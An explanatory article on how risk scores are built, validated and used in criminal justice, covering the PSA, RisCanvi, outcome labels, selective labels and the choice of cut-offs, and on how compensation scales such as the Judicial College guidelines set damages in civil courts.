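# Risk scores and compensation scales in criminal and civil courts: methodological precautions and known failures

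## What risk scores and compensation scales are, and where courts use them

A risk-assessment tool is a fixed procedure that uses facts about a person to estimate how likely a future event is, such as a new offence or a missed court date. The resulting number or category is the person's risk score. A compensation scale is a table or model, drawn from past judgments, that suggests an amount for a type of civil claim, such as a back injury. Criminal courts, prisons, parole boards and probation services use risk scores when deciding whom to release and how closely to supervise them. Civil judges use compensation scales to set damages, and lawyers and insurers use them to settle claims before they reach a judge.

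Risk scores and compensation scales both use records of past cases to produce a figure for a new one, and a person normally makes the final decision. A risk score is a forecast that later events can prove wrong, whereas a compensation scale describes what courts have awarded before. No later event will show whether £10,000 was the right amount for a back injury.

### One tool of each kind

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is among the best-known risk-assessment tools in the United States. Courts use it after an arrest, when a judge must decide whether the accused will wait for trial at home or in jail. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed it from about 750,000 cases in roughly 300 jurisdictions. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), the project that helps courts run the tool, reports in *About the Public Safety Assessment* that Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah have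 adopted it statewide.

The PSA uses nine facts: the person's age, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge is pending, and six items about past convictions, missed court dates and incarceration. According to APPR's *How the PSA Works*, it predicts failure to appear in court from four of these facts, a new arrest from seven, and a new arrest for violence from five. Each fact carries points. Fixed tables convert the point totals for failure to appear and new arrest into scores from 1 to 6, while the points for violence produce a yes-or-no flag.

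Each locality writes its own "release conditions matrix", a policy that matches scores to conditions of release. The Fresno County, California, leaflet *Public Safety Assessment* gives local success rates of 89% for a failure-to-appear score of 1 and 85% for a new-arrest score of 2. The judge makes the release decision and may follow the matrix or depart from it. A departure is called an override.

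The standard compensation scale in England and Wales is the Judicial College's book of guidelines on damages for personal injury. It first appeared in 1992, and every judge who hears civil cases receives a copy, as LexisNexis' *The Judicial College Guidelines* (2024) notes. A working party of two judges and three barristers compiles it. TGChambers' *Publication of the 18th edition of the Judicial College Guidelines* (2026) dates the current edition to 9 April 2026.

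The book covers general damages, the part of an award that pays for pain and for the loss of enjoyment of life, as opposed to lost wages or medical bills. It gives a bracket for each injury, and the judge chooses a sum in light of the facts. Scott (2026), in *Judicial College Guidelines (18th Edition)*, cites £428,850 to £533,720 for tetraplegia (paralysis of all four limbs) and £5,750 to £10,420 for a back injury that lasts 17 months. Much of the updating between editions only adjusts for inflation, so the tetraplegia bracket can rise without any new judgment on tetraplegia. The Retail Prices Index rose from 376.6 to 407.7, or about 8%, and multiplying the old tetraplegia floor of £396,140 by that ratio gives the new one.

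Unlike a tariff, guidelines of this sort do not bind the judge. Whiplash injuries have a statutory tariff, and Scott puts its payment for a 17-month injury at around £3,000, about half the lowest figure in the guideline bracket.

### From parole tables to machine learning

Risk scoring began with parole. In 1923 Hornell Hart proposed that parole boards score candidates on items that seemed to be associated with success, and in 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess carried out the idea. *Parole Prediction* (Schuessler, 1955) describes his method. Burgess took the records of 3,000 men paroled from three Illinois prisons and sorted them by 21 items, including type of offence, number of associates and nationality. A man earned one point for each item on which men in his category had violated parole less often than average. Among the 68 men with 16 or more points, 1.5% violated parole, compared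 with 76% of the 25 men with two to four points.

Few men had scores at these extremes. The table that Burgess printed covers 1,000 men, and the largest group in it, 287 men with seven to nine points, had a violation rate of 44%, close to a coin toss. A board that predicted failure only for the two lowest groups, where more than half of the men did fail, would have been wrong about 243 men. A board that ignored the table and predicted success for everybody would have been wrong about 285, so using the table would have reduced errors by 15%. Schuessler reports that Lloyd Ohlin and Otis Dudley Duncan calculated the same kind of figure for 22 published tables in 1949 and got an average of 16%. By 1955 Illinois was still the only state that kept such tables up to date and used them for parole.

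*Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* traces the early tables to the eugenic belief that inherent defects in certain classes of people cause crime. Burgess's items included nationality, which gives that account some support, although the origins of the early tables do not settle how later tools perform. Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) stresses that the PSA leaves out race, ethnicity and geography.

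Later histories usually count four generations of assessment (e.g., Council of State Governments Justice Center, 2013). In the first, professionals relied on unaided judgment. The second used tables of fixed facts like Burgess's, and the third used checklists that added things a person can change, such as employment or drug use. Tools in the fourth tie the assessment to a plan of supervision. The Level of Service Inventory-Revised, a checklist from the 1990s that grew out of clinical psychology and criminology, remains one of the most widely used in the world.

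Most risk tools in use add up weighted items, and machine learning has changed them less than the public debate about "algorithms" suggests. In *Man and Machine* (2026), Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review the research and identify only one deployed tool that used an advanced form of machine learning, a system at the Pennsylvania parole board that combines the results of many decision trees. One likely reason such tools are rare is that age, past convictions and a few similar facts contain little hidden structure for a learning algorithm to find. The PSA's weights seem to come from logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, rounded to whole numbers. A clerk could in principle score the PSA on paper, though APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids it, to avoid human error.

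A more important division in practice is between actuarial tools and structured professional judgment. An actuarial tool computes the result from the items, and the assessor cannot adjust it. In structured professional judgment, the assessor considers a set list of risk factors and then forms an overall view, usually "low", "moderate" or "high". The usual example is the HCR-20, which has 20 factors covering a person's history, clinical state and future management. *Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment*, a pilot study from November 2025, compares the two on the HCR-20. A "high" rating from such an instrument is not a probability, as *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* points out, and a court that reads it as one has misunderstood it.

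Both approaches seem to be more accurate than unaided judgment. Viljoen and colleagues (2025), in *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, pooled 31 studies with 45,673 judgments of risk and found that tools' total scores predicted offending significantly better. The two structured approaches are about equally accurate, according to Palo Alto University's *What do recent meta-analyses reveal about the comparison of structured professional judgment*, so the choice between them tends to depend on other factors. Clinicians like structured judgment because it can account for individual circumstances, which helps them plan treatment, but this flexibility also allows bias and disagreement between assessors.

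### Where scores enter a case

A single defendant may be scored several times, for different purposes. At the bail stage, the judge wants to know whether the defendant will come to court and stay out of trouble until trial, usually a matter of weeks or months. At sentencing, the judge considers punishment and deterrence as well as risk. In 2003, Virginia introduced a tool that recommends some low-risk offenders for diversion from prison, and the judge may reject the recommendation.

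In prison, staff assess "risk and needs" together, so the score informs decisions about programmes as well as security. When Congress was considering such a system for federal prisons, the Congressional Research Service (2015) set out the objections: some risk factors correlate with race, the tools apply a group's reoffending rate to an individual, and, according to critics, risk and needs call for separate assessments. Congress adopted such a system in the First Step Act of 2018. Parole boards, the original users, consult scores when deciding whether to release a prisoner early, and probation services use them to set the level of supervision.

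Courts also use scores in civil proceedings on child protection, protective orders against violent partners, and post-sentence detention of people thought dangerous. A score designed for one stage does not apply to another. The PSA covers the period before trial, so a sentencing judge cannot directly infer a defendant's risk over the next five years from a low PSA score.

Compensation scales are often used outside the courtroom. LexisNexis describes the Judicial College guidelines as the usual starting point for negotiation, and Scott observes that the inflation uplift by itself strengthens nearly every formal settlement offer claimants have already made and weakens nearly every one from defendants.

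### The error table

Any tool that sorts people into risk categories makes two kinds of mistake. Suppose a court releases 1,000 defendants and, according to its records, 300 reoffend and 700 do not. The tool had wrongly rated 210 of the 700 high risk. It had correctly rated 180 of the 300 high risk but missed the other 120.

| | Rated high risk | Not rated high risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 180 | 120 | 300 |
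| Did not reoffend | 210 | 490 | 700 |
| Total | 390 | 610 | 1,000 |

Four rates follow from the table, each with its own denominator:

- The base rate is the share of the whole group to whom the event happens: 300 / 1,000 = 30%.
- The false negative rate is the share of reoffenders whom the tool did not rate high risk: 120 / 300 = 40%.
- The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom it did rate high risk: 210 / 700 = 30%.
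- The positive predictive value is the share of high-risk people who reoffend: 180 / 390 = 46%.

In this example, 54% of the people rated high risk (210 of 390) do not reoffend, although the false positive rate is 30%. The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders who are rated high risk, which is easily mistaken for the share of the high-risk group who do not reoffend. The second share is larger here because non-reoffenders are so numerous that 30% of them outnumber the reoffenders rated high risk.

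Counting correct predictions doesn't help much either. The tool gets 670 people right, while a clerk who rated nobody high risk would get 700 right. The clerk's ratings would be useless because they would be the same for everyone, whereas the tool separates a group that reoffends at 46% from one that reoffends at 20% (120 of 610). The problem gets worse as the event gets rarer. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the example of an offence that fewer than 5% of people commit, where a model that never predicts the offence is right more than 95% of the time.

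The example is invented, but its numbers are plausible. With a cutoff of nine points or fewer, Burgess's table has a base rate of 29%, a false negative rate of 29%, a false positive rate of 27% and a positive predictive value of 51%. These figures make the table look slightly more accurate than it is, because Burgess tested it on the same men he used to derive the points. Palo Alto University gives a mean positive predictive value of 41% for tools that predict violence.

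The rates depend on the cut-off, the score at which a person moves into a higher risk category. A lower cut-off correctly flags more of the 300 but also wrongly flags more of the 700. Whether it is worse to miss one of the 300 or wrongly flag one of the 700 is a value judgment that statistics cannot settle. The table also assumes that all 1,000 people were released. If the judge had jailed 200 of them, nobody could say which cells of the table they belonged in. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

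### How CEPEJ ranked the uses

Nobody can draw up an error table of this kind for a compensation scale, because there is no event to check it against. The amounts in a scale depend heavily on who set the past awards, as differences within the United Kingdom show. The fifth edition of the Judicial Studies Board for Northern Ireland's *Guidelines for the Assessment of General Damages in Personal Injury Cases*, since replaced, gave a range of £475,000 to £700,000 for quadriplegia (tetraplegia). The top of that range is far above the 2026 English maximum, even though the English figure reflects several more years of inflation. The guidelines' first committee attributed the higher awards in Northern Ireland largely to juries, which set damages there until 1987.

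The European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), the Council of Europe's commission on how courts work, was nevertheless more worried about risk scores than about compensation scales. In December 2018 it adopted a charter on artificial intelligence in the courts, published as the *European Ethical Charter on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Judicial Systems* (2019), with an appendix that ranks uses under four headings.

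| CEPEJ's heading | Examples |
|---|---|
| Uses to be encouraged | Better search of case law; chatbots that help people find legal information |
| Possible uses, requiring considerable methodological precautions | Scales for civil disputes; online dispute resolution |
| Uses to be considered following additional scientific studies | Profiling of judges; prediction of court decisions |
| Uses to be considered with the most extreme reservations | Profiling of individuals in criminal cases; a "quantity-based norm" |

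CEPEJ's main worry about compensation scales was that an average means little unless one knows what determined the awards. It objected more fundamentally to criminal profiling, arguing that such tools discriminate and that they treat a person's future as fixed, whereas European penal policy aims at rehabilitation.

The evidence behind the lowest tier is weaker than its strong wording suggests. CEPEJ relied on criticism by ProPublica and Big Brother Watch of two tools, COMPAS in the United States and HART in the United Kingdom, and wrote that crime figures for some African-Americans had raised the risk factor for all of them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that risk-assessment tools do not take race as an input, but commonly use age, which correlates with race in American data. CEPEJ's concern about discrimination still holds, but its account of the mechanism is too simple. The Charter is not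 binding, but CEPEJ still works from it, and in June 2025 revised its *Assessment Tool for the Operationalisation of the European Ethical Charter* (2025), which helps courts apply the Charter.

The "quantity-based norm" in the bottom tier also matters for civil courts. CEPEJ uses the term for a system that shows a judge the mass of other judges' decisions and ties the next decision to them. A compensation scale is therefore tolerable as long as judges feel free to depart from it, and gets closer to the bottom tier as they feel less free to do so. When Lord Justice MacDermott introduced Northern Ireland's first guidelines in 1996, he likewise conceded that guidelines might harden into norms. He advised judges to reach a tentative figure from the facts of the injury and then check it against the guidelines.

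## The outcome being predicted: arrest, conviction or return to prison

The error table in the previous section sorted 1,000 people by whether they had reoffended according to a court's records. No risk-assessment tool has better data, because nobody has a complete list of crimes. An offence enters the data only if somebody reports it or the police discover it, and it counts against a person only if the police identify them. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) cites survey estimates that only about two in five violent victimisations in the United States in 2019 were reported to the police.

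The recorded event that a tool predicts is its outcome label. Four labels are common, and each has its own gaps.

| Outcome label | What it misses | What it wrongly includes |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrest | Offences that nobody reports or the police do not solve | Arrests of innocent people |
| Reconviction | The same, plus offences whose prosecution fails or is still pending | Wrongful convictions |
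| Return to prison | The same, plus offences that courts punish without prison | Breaches of parole rules; old offences that reach sentence late |
| Failure to appear | Defendants in jail, who have no chance to miss a court date | Dates missed through illness or confusion, if the court records them like flight |

Return to prison is one of the hardest of these labels to interpret. A parolee can go back to prison for breaking a condition of release without committing a new crime. Courts can also be so slow that a person serves one sentence and then returns for a crime committed before that sentence. Singh and Castillo (2026) point out this second problem in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, a study of RisCanvi, a Catalan tool that predicts return to prison under a new sentence. They still object to using rearrest instead, partly because an arrest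 has not been through a trial.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi have more confidence in studies that use failure to appear, because the court records it and the figure does not depend on how many officers patrol a neighbourhood. That is a good reason to trust the measurement, but failure to appear does not measure danger, so a judge worried about violence learns little from it.

### Follow-up periods and broad definitions

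The US Bureau of Justice Statistics has followed two large groups of people released from state prisons. Durose, Cooper and Snyder report on those released in 2005, and the Bureau's *Recidivism of Prisoners Released in 34 States in 2012* covers the later group. The later group's three-year return-to-prison figure comes from the extract in LexBlog's *BJS releases notable new recidivism data for 2012 released state prisons* (2021).

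| Outcome label | Released in 2005 | Released in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Arrest within 3 years | 67.8% | 62% |
| Arrest within 5 years | 76.6% | 71% |
| Return to prison within 3 years | 49.7% | 39% |
| Return to prison within 5 years | 55.1% | 46% |

The "recidivism rate" of the 2012 group was therefore 71% for arrest or 39% for return to prison, measured over different follow-up periods. Some of the difference may be geographical, because the arrest figures cover 34 states and the prison figures only 21. But a score of "50% risk" would mean below-average risk if it predicted arrest and above-average risk if it predicted return to prison.

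Adding two years of follow-up raised the arrest rate by nine percentage points for the 2012 group. A longer period captures more reoffending but delays the test of the tool. Eleven percent of the 2012 group were arrested outside the state that released them, so a study that used only one state's police files would miss some people who reoffended.

The breadth of the definition matters as much as the period. "Any arrest" includes drunk driving and disorderly conduct as well as robbery. Public-order offences, which include the first two and weapons violations, were the most common reason for rearrest. The Council on Criminal Justice's *New National Recidivism Report* puts the figure at 54% for the 2012 releases. Such a broad definition makes even a relatively safe group look dangerous, since 61% of prisoners aged 40 or older at release were arrested again within five years. Counting only violent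 arrests necessarily lowers the base rate, so the same cut-off will produce a different mix of errors.

### Why a validation study can miss biased policing

Suppose that 1,000 people released from prison move to each of two towns, and that 400 in each town commit one new offence. The police arrest half of these offenders in the first town and a quarter in the second, so the records contain 200 rearrests in the first town and 100 in the second. A tool built on these records will estimate a risk of 20% for people in the first town and 10% for people in the second if its inputs include their address or anything that correlates with it.

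If the tool is tested on the following year's releases and the police have not changed their habits, 20% and 10% will have a new arrest, as predicted, and the tool will appear perfectly calibrated. But its estimates of offending are too low for both towns, and they differ even though the true rate is 40% in each. The test can't reveal these errors because it relies on the same faulty records as the training data. A larger sample would make the estimates more precise without correcting them.

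The same problem affects the score's inputs, because past arrests undercount past offences, and do so unevenly. According to Singh and Castillo, rearrest labels can also reinforce bias through feedback loops.

This worry is strongest for drug and traffic offences, which the police often find by looking for them, and for which racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest. Defenders of risk-assessment tools therefore recommend testing the tools on arrests for violent offences, for three reasons. Victims' descriptions of violent offenders roughly match the racial make-up of the people whom police arrest. Studies of crimes known to the police have found lower arrest rates for Black violent offenders than for white ones. Officers also have less discretion over arrests when the crime is violent.

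Fogliato and colleagues tested this reply on about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016, each with one victim and one offender. They confirmed the second piece of evidence, finding that police made an arrest in 56% of incidents with a white offender and 42% of those with a Black offender. The gap was wide for aggravated assault (62% against 44%) and robbery (36% against 19%), and small for murder (73% against 67%) and rape (27% against 25%).

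Much of the gap came from where the crimes happened. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54% in and around Nashville. Black and white offenders had similar chances of arrest within each area. But Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's incidents with a Black offender and only 5% of those with a white offender, so the state as a whole had a large racial gap in arrest rates. The police may put less effort into cases in neglected neighbourhoods, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. The data could not separate these explanations from differences in how departments record crime.

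Fogliato and colleagues also tried to isolate the effect of race with a regression that controlled for the circumstances of each crime. The estimated effects were mostly small, and their size and even direction depended on which crimes were in the sample, so no single estimate of the effect of race is reliable.

I think the defenders' reply is partly right. In these 16 states, violent arrests do not seem to exaggerate Black offending relative to white offending, and for robbery and assault they probably understate it. But that finding compares group averages, while a risk score is used to judge one person. A tool trained on Tennessee's arrests would tend to underestimate reoffending by people in Memphis. It could also underestimate the risk from sex offenders, since police made an arrest in only about a quarter of rapes, compared with roughly half of aggravated assaults. The study covers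 only crimes known to police, and some departments may not have submitted incidents that ended without an arrest.

### Defendants who have no outcome

Pretrial prediction also has a selective labels problem, because defendants whom a judge detains have no outcome to record. Developers therefore build a tool using data only on released defendants, even though courts apply it to all defendants.

The missing outcomes of detained defendants bias the tool because judges detain people they think are risky, often for reasons that no database contains. Random detention would do little harm. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records, and 50 of them make threats in the courtroom. The judge detains those 50 and releases the rest, and five of the released defendants (10%) reoffend. If 20 of the detained defendants would have reoffended, the true rate for the whole group is 25%. The tool will give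 all 100 a risk of 10%, and that estimate will look correct in a validation study of released defendants.

Court files can conceal the gap because jailers bring detained defendants to court, so they do appear. Steging and Zbiegień (2026), in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, studied 90,732 cases from Pennsylvania and found a failure to appear in only 0.01% of those where the judge had denied bail, typically because of an escape or a death. Money bail makes it harder to say who counts as released. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that the judge sets an amount, which the defendant may or may not pay, so a defendant's savings also help determine whether there is an outcome to observe.

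Steging and Zbiegień compared five ways of treating detained defendants:

- keep the court appearances in the file as they are;
- count every detained defendant as a failure to appear;
- leave detained defendants out;
- leave them out, but give more weight to released defendants who resemble them;
- give each detained defendant an outcome based on the 52 most similar released defendants.

When each method was used to train three types of model, the choice of method changed the predictions more than the choice of model did, although nobody can check which method is right. Reweighting made almost no difference compared with leaving detained defendants out. It also assumes that every defendant had some chance of release, but *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that some offenders may not be eligible for bail.

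### Using lenient judges to fill the gap

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used differences between judges to learn something about detained defendants. New York City assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges released many more defendants than others.

Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 70 of 100. Random assignment makes the two groups of 100 comparable. The researcher starts with the lenient judge's 90 released defendants, whose outcomes are known, and has an algorithm pick the 20 riskiest for detention, leaving 70. If fewer of these 70 fail than of the strict judge's 70, the algorithm has chosen better than the strict judge, and the researcher has not had to guess what any detained person would have done.

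The strict judges detained extra people from across the range of predicted risk, rather than concentrating on the riskiest defendants. In simulations, following the algorithm's predictions could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. "Crime" here mainly meant failure to appear in court, so the first figure does not mean that offences such as robbery would fall by 24.7%.

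The method works only if assignment is close to random and lenient judges are no better than strict ones at reading what the records leave out. If lenient judges are better at this, the people they release will be unusually safe, and the algorithm will get the credit for the judges' skill. The judges must also be trying to prevent the outcome that the researcher measures. This is more plausible for bail, where the law gives judges a narrow task, than for sentencing, where they also consider punishment. Even the most lenient judges detain some defendants, and for these people Kleinberg and colleagues had to try a range of assumptions.

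Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2024 study of the same data that supports a more modest conclusion. In it, Ashesh Rambachan made weaker assumptions about what judges want and estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing judges' decisions where they made such mistakes improved results, but the case for replacing all of their decisions depended on how one weighs detention against misconduct.

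*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) uses leniency differently. It considers a hypothetical "supremely lenient" judge who releases nearly everybody, so the misconduct rate among the defendants she releases would be close to the rate for all defendants. No such judge exists, so the paper extrapolates her rate from those of the most lenient judges. If misconduct among released defendants were 27% for judges who release 70%, 29% for those who release 80% and 31% for those who release 90%, a straight line would reach 33% at full release.

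Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, use this idea to build a tool. They estimate how misconduct relates to each input among all defendants, including detained ones, and fit the tool to those estimates. In New York City, this reduced the mean squared error (the average squared difference between prediction and outcome) by about 12.5% compared with a conventional model. It barely changed the racial gap in scores among defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Reducing that gap required a separate correction to the inputs.

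The accuracy gain is an estimate, because it includes people whose outcomes nobody observed. Some judges in the data released 85% or more of defendants, but none released all of them, so the result assumes that the trend across judges continues up to a release rate of 100%. The method also assumes that judges affect misconduct only through the decision to release. Misconduct still includes rearrest, and Arnold and colleagues acknowledge in their 2022 paper that heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods could account for some of the measured difference in risk. Comparing judges can't correct for uneven recording by the police, though it can help with missing outcomes.

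### Precautions

The simplest precaution is to name the measured outcome wherever the score appears. A judge learns far more from "Of people with this score, 35% were arrested for any offence within two years of release" than from "35% risk of reoffending". If the outcome is return to prison, the report should specify whether that includes returns for breaching parole.

A validation study should also test the tool against several outcomes, such as any arrest, violent arrest and reconviction. If a tool predicts arrests well but convictions poorly, its scores may reflect police attention as much as offending. Similar results across these outcomes are only weak evidence that the tool predicts offending, because all of the outcomes begin with the police. Checking calibration separately for each police area would help expose cases like Memphis and Nashville, though it would not show whether offending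 or policing explained the difference. Surveys in which people report their own offences avoid police records, but they mostly cover young people in a few places.

A study of a pretrial tool should report how many defendants were detained and how much the results depend on them. In Arnold and colleagues' New York data, judges released 72% of defendants, and 30% of those released missed court or were rearrested. The base rate for all defendants could therefore be anywhere from about 22%, if none of those detained would have missed court or been rearrested, to about 50%, if all of them would have.

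Neither extreme is likely, but together they show how much the missing outcomes could matter. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) takes a less extreme approach. It assumes that judges saw some unrecorded factor, then varies the strength of that factor to see how much the estimated rate of failure to appear changes. In a large city with many judges, researchers can narrow the range further by using differences in the judges' leniency. A court with only one or two judges can't do this, and its validation study should report the range.

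## How items, weights and cut-offs are chosen

After choosing an outcome label, developers select the items, give each one a weight, usually round the weights to whole points, and set the cut-offs that turn a score into "low", "medium" or "high". Past cases can guide the first three steps, but setting the cut-offs is a value judgment.

### From items to points

Developers look for facts that were associated with the outcome in past cases. *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction* (Zeng, Ustun and Rudin, 2015) used the records of 33,796 people released from American prisons in 1994. Within three years, police had rearrested 70% of those with five or more prior arrests and 32% of those with none. The rearrest rate also differed by age, at 71% for people released at 18 to 24 and 41% for people released at 40 or older.

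Whether an item belongs in a score depends on more than how strongly it is associated with the outcome. Zeng and colleagues left out race because including it would have ruled out uses such as sentencing, and they left out drug treatment because fewer than 14% of the records had a usable entry. The developers of RisCanvi, the Catalan prison tool, used statistical tests and expert opinion to reduce more than 100 candidate items to 43. Twenty are "static" items, such as age at the first offence, and 23 are "dynamic" ones that can change, such as education. Lack of money, one of the dynamic items, may well predict reoffending, but someone still has to decide whether poverty should count against a prisoner in a parole decision.

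The usual way to set the weights is logistic regression, which finds the weights that make the recorded outcomes most probable. Suppose that it produces this formula:

log-odds = −2.0 + 0.8 (if under 25) + 0.3 × (number of prior arrests)

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of reoffending. Converting back gives p = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)). A 22-year-old with three prior arrests has log-odds of −2.0 + 0.8 + 0.9 = −0.3, which is a probability of 43%. With two prior arrests, he would have log-odds of −0.6, or 35%. When the man with three arrests turns 25, the 0.8 for age no longer applies, and his estimated risk drops to 25%. Such a sudden drop is implausible, and it comes from the developers' decision to treat age as a yes-or-no item.

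Most tools then use rounded weights so that staff can add them up. If one point stands for 0.5, each prior arrest (0.3) rounds to one point and being under 25 (0.8) rounds to two. The 22-year-old with three arrests now has five points, and so does a 30-year-old with five arrests, whose risk under the original formula was 38%. After rounding, a 40% cut-off can no longer separate the two men. Smaller units reduce the problem but make the arithmetic longer.

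### What a cut-off assumes

With a cut-off of 40%, the 22-year-old is classed as high risk with three prior arrests but not with two. The formula does not determine where the cut-off should be.

The right place for it depends on the costs of the two errors. If a person's probability of reoffending is p, a "high" rating is wrong with probability 1 − p, and any lower rating is wrong with probability p. The "high" rating has the lower expected cost when p is greater than

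cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative).

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) give the same formula in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*. By this formula, a 40% cut-off implies that missing a reoffender is 1.5 times as bad as wrongly rating somebody high risk. If a miss were three times as bad, the cut-off would be 25%, and a 22-year-old would reach it with one prior arrest. If a wrong high-risk rating were twice as bad as a miss, the cut-off would be 67%, and he would need seven prior arrests to reach it.

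The harm from false positives and from missed reoffenders differs between stages of a case, so one cut-off is unlikely to suit all of them. Zeng and colleagues argue that sentencing calls for few false positives, while a first screening should miss few people who will reoffend. They also complain that agencies often pick their cut-offs arbitrarily, for example at 30% and 60%. Choosing a cut-off implies a ratio between the two harms, even if the agency has never discussed them. Publishing that ratio next to the cut-off would let a judge or legislator object to it.

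The formula works only if the probabilities are accurate. If a tool overestimates everybody's risk, a 40% cut-off will flag people whose real risk is 30%, and the agency will apply a harsher policy than it meant to.

### Simple scores against complex models

Logistic regression is one of several ways to combine the items.

| Method | How it sets the weights | How a person can check the result |
|---|---|---|
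| Unit-weighted checklist | Every item counts one point, as in Burgess's parole table | Count the items |
| Logistic regression | A computer finds the best-fitting decimal weights | Apply the formula with a calculator |
| Sparse integer score | A computer searches for a few items with small whole-number weights | Add up the points on paper |
| Boosted trees | A computer builds a long series of small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones | Rely on software that estimates each item's contribution |

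The sparse integer score avoids the rounding problem because the computer uses only whole numbers from the start. The result can look like an old-fashioned checklist. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) presents a score for Broward County, Florida, with three items worth one point each: being 31 or younger, having at least four prior misdemeanour charges, and having been charged within the last three years. The risk of a new charge within two years is 12% at zero points, 27% at one, 50% at two and 73% at three. In Kentucky, the same method produced a score that gives one point each for reaching two, three and five prior arrests and does not use age.

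Criminologists have argued for years about whether complex models predict reoffending better than simple ones. Zeng and colleagues compared nine methods on data about prisoners released in 1994. For rearrest on any charge, eight of the methods had an AUC (the chance that a random reoffender scores higher than a random non-reoffender) of 0.72 or 0.73, and the ninth, a single decision tree, had an AUC of 0.68. A score with whole-number weights and at most eight items reached 0.72, compared with 0.73 for boosted trees.

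The gap was wider for murder and manslaughter, for which police rearrested only 0.7% of the group. Boosted trees had an AUC of 0.70 and the integer score had 0.62. One version of ordinary logistic regression reached 0.68, so most of the loss came from restricting the score to a few whole numbers. Random forests, another complex method, had an AUC of 0.50, which is no better than chance.

Wang and colleagues found much the same with newer data. For offences within two years, the best interpretable model's AUC was within 1.7 percentage points of the best black-box model's for every type of crime in Broward County, and within 0.9 points in Kentucky. With about 250,000 records in the Kentucky data, complex models should have had a good chance of finding hidden patterns. Boosted trees came first on all 12 prediction tasks there, but by small margins.

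Interpretable models vary widely in complexity, however. The three-point Kentucky score did worse than the other interpretable models and was slightly behind the Public Safety Assessment at predicting new offences in general. One of the models that did better had 28 yes-or-no conditions built from 14 items. A court can publish a model of that size and a lawyer can check it, but few people would want to calculate its score by hand.

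Cynthia Rudin co-wrote both studies and helped develop the integer scores they test, so a comparison by other researchers, such as the one from Catalonia, is valuable.

### Rebuilding RisCanvi

Catalan prisons have used RisCanvi since 2009. It applies logistic regression to its items and sorts prisoners into low, medium and high risk. Prison staff consider the result when they prepare reports for parole decisions, change the conditions of a sentence or plan rehabilitation.

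RisCanvi needs data on who returned to prison for a new crime, which officials had been working out by hand, slowly and irregularly. Singh and Castillo wrote a computer program that applied the legal rules, then revised it until its labels matched those of researchers at the Catalan Department of Justice, who checked samples and explained the mistakes. The program produced data on 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019, about 17 times as many as RisCanvi had been trained on.

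The test set was the 1,881 people released in 2019, of whom 29% reoffended within five years. Singh and Castillo compared RisCanvi with CatBoost, a boosted-tree program, and with an integer score whose weights could not be negative, so that progress in rehabilitation could never raise a prisoner's risk score. The last row of the table shows a rule that gives each prisoner the lowest of 78 integer scores.

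| Method | False negative rate | False positive rate | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi | 84.3% | 5.2% | 71.5% | 55.3% |
| CatBoost | 12.1% | 46.6% | 63.6% | 70.7% |
| Integer score | 17.0% | 43.0% | 64.6% | 70.0% |
| Lowest of 78 integer scores | 31.1% | 27.8% | 71.2% | 70.6% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates high risk and the share of non-reoffenders whom it does not. A coin toss would score 50%. Balanced accuracy is more useful here than ordinary accuracy, because rating nobody high risk would have given an ordinary accuracy of about 71%, the same as RisCanvi's.

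The integer score and CatBoost perform almost equally well. This weakens a recommendation in *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit of RisCanvi by the Spanish data firm Dribia. Dribia trained CatBoost, found that it improved on the existing tool's AUC by 3% to 30%, depending on the outcome, and advised the prison service to adopt a similar modern model. But the audit compared a new complex model with an old simple one. When Singh and Castillo also trained a simple model on new data, it did about as well as CatBoost, so the complexity itself seems to have contributed little to the improvement.

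Singh and Castillo found that RisCanvi missed 84% of the people who reoffended. This is partly because of where its cut-offs lie. Dribia had found a similar miss rate of 81%, with a false positive rate of 6%, in data on people released in 2015. It counted only a "high" rating as a prediction of reoffending, so a prisoner who was rated medium and then reoffended was a miss. Singh and Castillo's figures are close enough to suggest that they counted in the same way. Dribia explained that the cut-offs keep false positives low, which inevitably means many misses. Euronews (2024) reported the tool's detection errors under a heading that blamed "political decisions", which is a fair description of choosing a cut-off.

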